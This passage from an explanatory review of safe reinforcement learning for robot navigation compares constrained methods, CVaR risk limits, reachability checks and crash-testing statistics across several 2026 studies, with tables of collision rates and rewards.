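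Ordinary training settings can also change the ranking. One is the clip threshold, which limits how much a single update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced it from 0.3 to 0.1, the block-pushing rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from 25–34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS, while their costs stayed close to the limit. A method may therefore win on this benchmark because it was better tuned rather than because it handles cost better.

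They also trained PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. This shape is expected in theory. An agent can mix the best policies for limits of 15 and 35, as the robot on the slope mixes its two routes, so the best reward at 25 must be at least halfway between the best rewards at 15 and 35. On the slope, each percentage point of permitted crash risk adds 2.5 points of expected return up to a risk of 5%, and nothing beyond that.

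Final scores leave out violations during training. In the easiest speed-limit task, all the constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training ended up safe, but all except FOCOPS broke the limit at some point. P3O exceeded it by more than 25 on average over all of training.

Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved. On five of the eight tasks, no method tested learned a useful policy from 64 × 64 pixel images, not even PPO, which was trained without a safety limit. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it did with the usual sensor readings, and the safe methods no longer met the limit reliably.

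The number of training runs also matters. With two runs per method, the margin of error averaged about 90% of the mean score. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, which made the results look more certain than they were.

### A driver with no violations

Unlike the agents in CRAX, those in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) could not observe their costs. They observed their rewards but had to infer from demonstrations what was unsafe. A person used a keyboard to drive simulated robots through four Safety Gymnasium tasks, and each learning method received 40 of these demonstrations per task. The researchers' method, SafeQIL, estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations and penalises the agent in unfamiliar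 states. The comparison includes SAC, a standard method that ignores safety.

| Task | SAC: reward | SAC: cost | SafeQIL: reward | SafeQIL: cost | Human: reward | Human: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 | 49 | 5.3 | 34 | 11.4 | 0 |
| Point Circle | 58.8 | 392 | 27.1 | 29 | 24.3 | 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5 | 299 | −3.8 | 70 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Car Push | 1.5 | 245 | −0.6 | 57 | 7.5 | 0 |

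SafeQIL reduced the cost on all four tasks, by 30% to 93%, but never to the customary limit of 25. Its reward was negative on the two car tasks, so the robot had largely stopped performing them. Another method, VICRL, did better on Point Circle, with almost the same reward as SafeQIL and a cost of 5.5.

The human demonstrations contained no violations. The person earned between 41% and 72% of SAC's reward on three tasks, and about five times SAC's reward on Car Push. Safe policies with a decent reward therefore exist on all four tasks, but the learning methods failed to find them. SAC's violations on Car Push weren't necessary for a high reward, since the person earned more without any.

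### When a collision ends the episode

Some navigation studies end the episode at the first collision, which is closer to the problem on the slope. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot crossing a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for a collision, and earns smaller rewards for progress on the way. A safety layer checks each movement the policy proposes. If the movement would be too dangerous under the worst predicted obstacle movements, the layer replaces it with the nearest one that meets the safety condition.

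| | Without the safety layer | With the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 19.6% | 2.6% |
| Average time of successful runs | 6.4 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Average return | 3.31 | 3.21 |

The faster policy collided more than seven times as often but had a slightly higher average return, so a risk-neutral designer would have no reason to add the safety layer. However, the gap in return is too small to be sure of. In the study's main comparison, the safer method has the same collision rate but an average return of 2.38 and a time of 6.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

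*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares limits on expected cost with limits on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. It simulates a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a 10-metre square with eight obstacles. Each step within 50 centimetres of an obstacle has a cost of 1, and coming within 40 centimetres counts as a collision. The paper's own method, VIA, aims to keep the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes below 10.

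| Method | Limit on | Reached the goal | Collided | Average cost | States that passed the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| TD7 | Nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | – | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
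| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

He and colleagues take VIA's low collision rate as evidence for CVaR. But the other two CVaR methods collided more often than RCPO, which limits only the average, and SAC-Lagrangian collided more often than either method without a limit. How a method estimates and enforces its limit seems to matter at least as much as whether it limits CVaR or the average. The test was also small, with five training runs and ten fixed routes. If each trained policy drove each route once, a single collision would change the rate by two percentage points, so VIA's lead over RCPO could amount to one or two collisions.

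They also varied the share of episodes that VIA's limit covers. The collision rate was 12% when the limit applied to the worst 90% of episodes, 10% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst tenth. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 86% to 98.3%. Caution seems to have no downside here, but this is partly because a success rate ignores travel time. On the slope, the detour also has a higher success rate than the shortcut, but that rate would not count the detour's 20 extra steps.

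### Checking actions the robot did not take

The last column of the table comes from *reachability verification*, a calculation that covers every action a trained network could choose if its inputs were slightly wrong. He and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.01 in each input and computed guaranteed bounds on the robot's speed and turning rate. They then simulated nine combinations of speed and turning rate within these bounds. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision before the robot's next decision.

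RCPO had the lowest average cost, at 1.17 against VIA's 1.52, but 2.6% of its states failed the check, compared with 0.9% of VIA's. Average cost covers only what happened on the robot's actual path, so a robot that repeatedly passes just outside the half-metre zone has a cost of zero, even if a small sensor error would have steered it into an obstacle.

The check does not reliably predict collisions either. TD3 passed it in more states than RCPO did but collided almost four times as often. The check looks only one decision ahead, so a robot can pass it while heading into a place it can't get out of. The collision test also samples only nine actions from the range that the mathematical guarantee covers.

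VIA then controlled a different robot, a physical Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation. The robot collided in 8% of 500 trials, almost five times the simulated rate, and reached the goal in 90%. The share of states that passed the check barely changed, at 99.2%. He et al. attribute the higher collision rate to sensor noise, delays in the robot's response and other difficulties of physical deployment.

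### The single worst predicted future

Looking one step ahead is not enough when obstacles move. A doorway may be clear when the robot commits to it and blocked by the time it gets there. Han and Zhu developed a planner called RCSP for such cases. It doesn't learn a policy. Before each movement, it simulates a number of possible futures in which the obstacles stand still, keep their speed, give way or move aggressively. Futures that fit the obstacles' recent behaviour get more weight. The planner then scores each possible movement:

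score = average progress − λ · (average risk in the worst fraction α of futures)

Here λ sets the weight on risk, and a separate safety filter checks the chosen movement before the robot makes it.

Han and Zhu argue against the more cautious approach of using only the risk in the worst simulated future, because one extreme or faulty simulation would then decide the score. The robot might brake, hesitate, take needless detours or never finish, even if nearly all the futures were safe. CVaR lies between this worst-case measure and average risk, which can hide a rare but serious danger among many harmless futures.

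The slope example shows how chance causes the hesitation. If the robot simulates 20 trips by the shortcut before choosing a route, at least one crashes 64% of the time. A robot that judges each route by its worst simulated trip would therefore choose the detour 64% of the time and the shortcut otherwise. If it planned again at every step, it could keep switching routes. With CVaR at α = 0.5, one crash among the 20 lowers the shortcut's score only to 75, still above the detour's 70. The robot would choose the detour only if two or more trips crashed, which happens 26% of the time.

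Han and Zhu did not test the worst-future planner, so their explanation of detours and stalling remains theoretical. They did compare CVaR with average risk in 60 simulated runs through narrow passages with moving obstacles. The safety filter mattered far more than the choice of risk measure. With the filter on, the CVaR planner reached the goal every time, and the average-risk planner collided once. With it off, the CVaR planner reached the goal in 18% of runs, collided in 47% and ran out of time in 35%.

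On DynaBARN, an independently designed public benchmark, RCSP succeeded in 80% of runs, while two established planners succeeded in 97% and 93%. RCSP also took about half a second per decision in the narrow passages, which is slow when a moving obstacle is about to close the gap.

### Crashes too rare for the test

A policy that completes the 128 test episodes used in CRAX without a crash could still have a crash probability of up to 2.3% per episode, at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. The next table compares the chance of a crash-free test with the chance that an irreplaceable robot survives 100 missions.

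| Crash probability per episode | Chance of no crash in 128 episodes | Chance of surviving 100 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2.3% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 28% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 90% |

The test would almost certainly expose the danger of the shortcut on the slope. But a policy with a 1% crash probability has a better than one in four chance of finishing the test without a crash, and it would probably lose the robot within 100 missions. Testing many policies and keeping the one with the fewest crashes makes this problem worse. Out of 20 policies with a 1% crash probability, on average five or six would finish the test without a crash.

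Comparing two policies takes even more data. A researcher needs about 2,300 episodes with each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% crash probability from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level.

Fast simulators can run these tests quickly. CRAX runs the Goal task at about a million steps per second on one graphics processor, or roughly 1,000 episodes per second. At that speed, the 3,000 crash-free episodes needed to show a crash probability below 0.1% would take about three seconds, and the 300,000 needed for 0.001% would take about five minutes. Benchmarks could therefore report much stronger evidence about rare crashes than they do now, provided the simulator includes the events that cause them.

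Simulated robot benchmarks would also have to count a crash as a permanent loss. In the navigation studies by Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues, a collision ends only the current episode. Patel and Ruszczyński's underwater robot can be destroyed partway through a mission, and Löhr and colleagues' driving map has rare fatal hazards, but both tests use simple grids and neither carries the loss over to later missions.

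Physical tests are far more limited. Even if the Jackal had completed all 500 trials without a collision, its collision probability could still have been as high as 0.6%. Simulated sensors also make hazards too easy to detect. In Safety Gymnasium, the robot's lidar detects hazards from a distance, whereas a robot on a real slope may not be able to tell loose rock from solid rock until it starts to slip.
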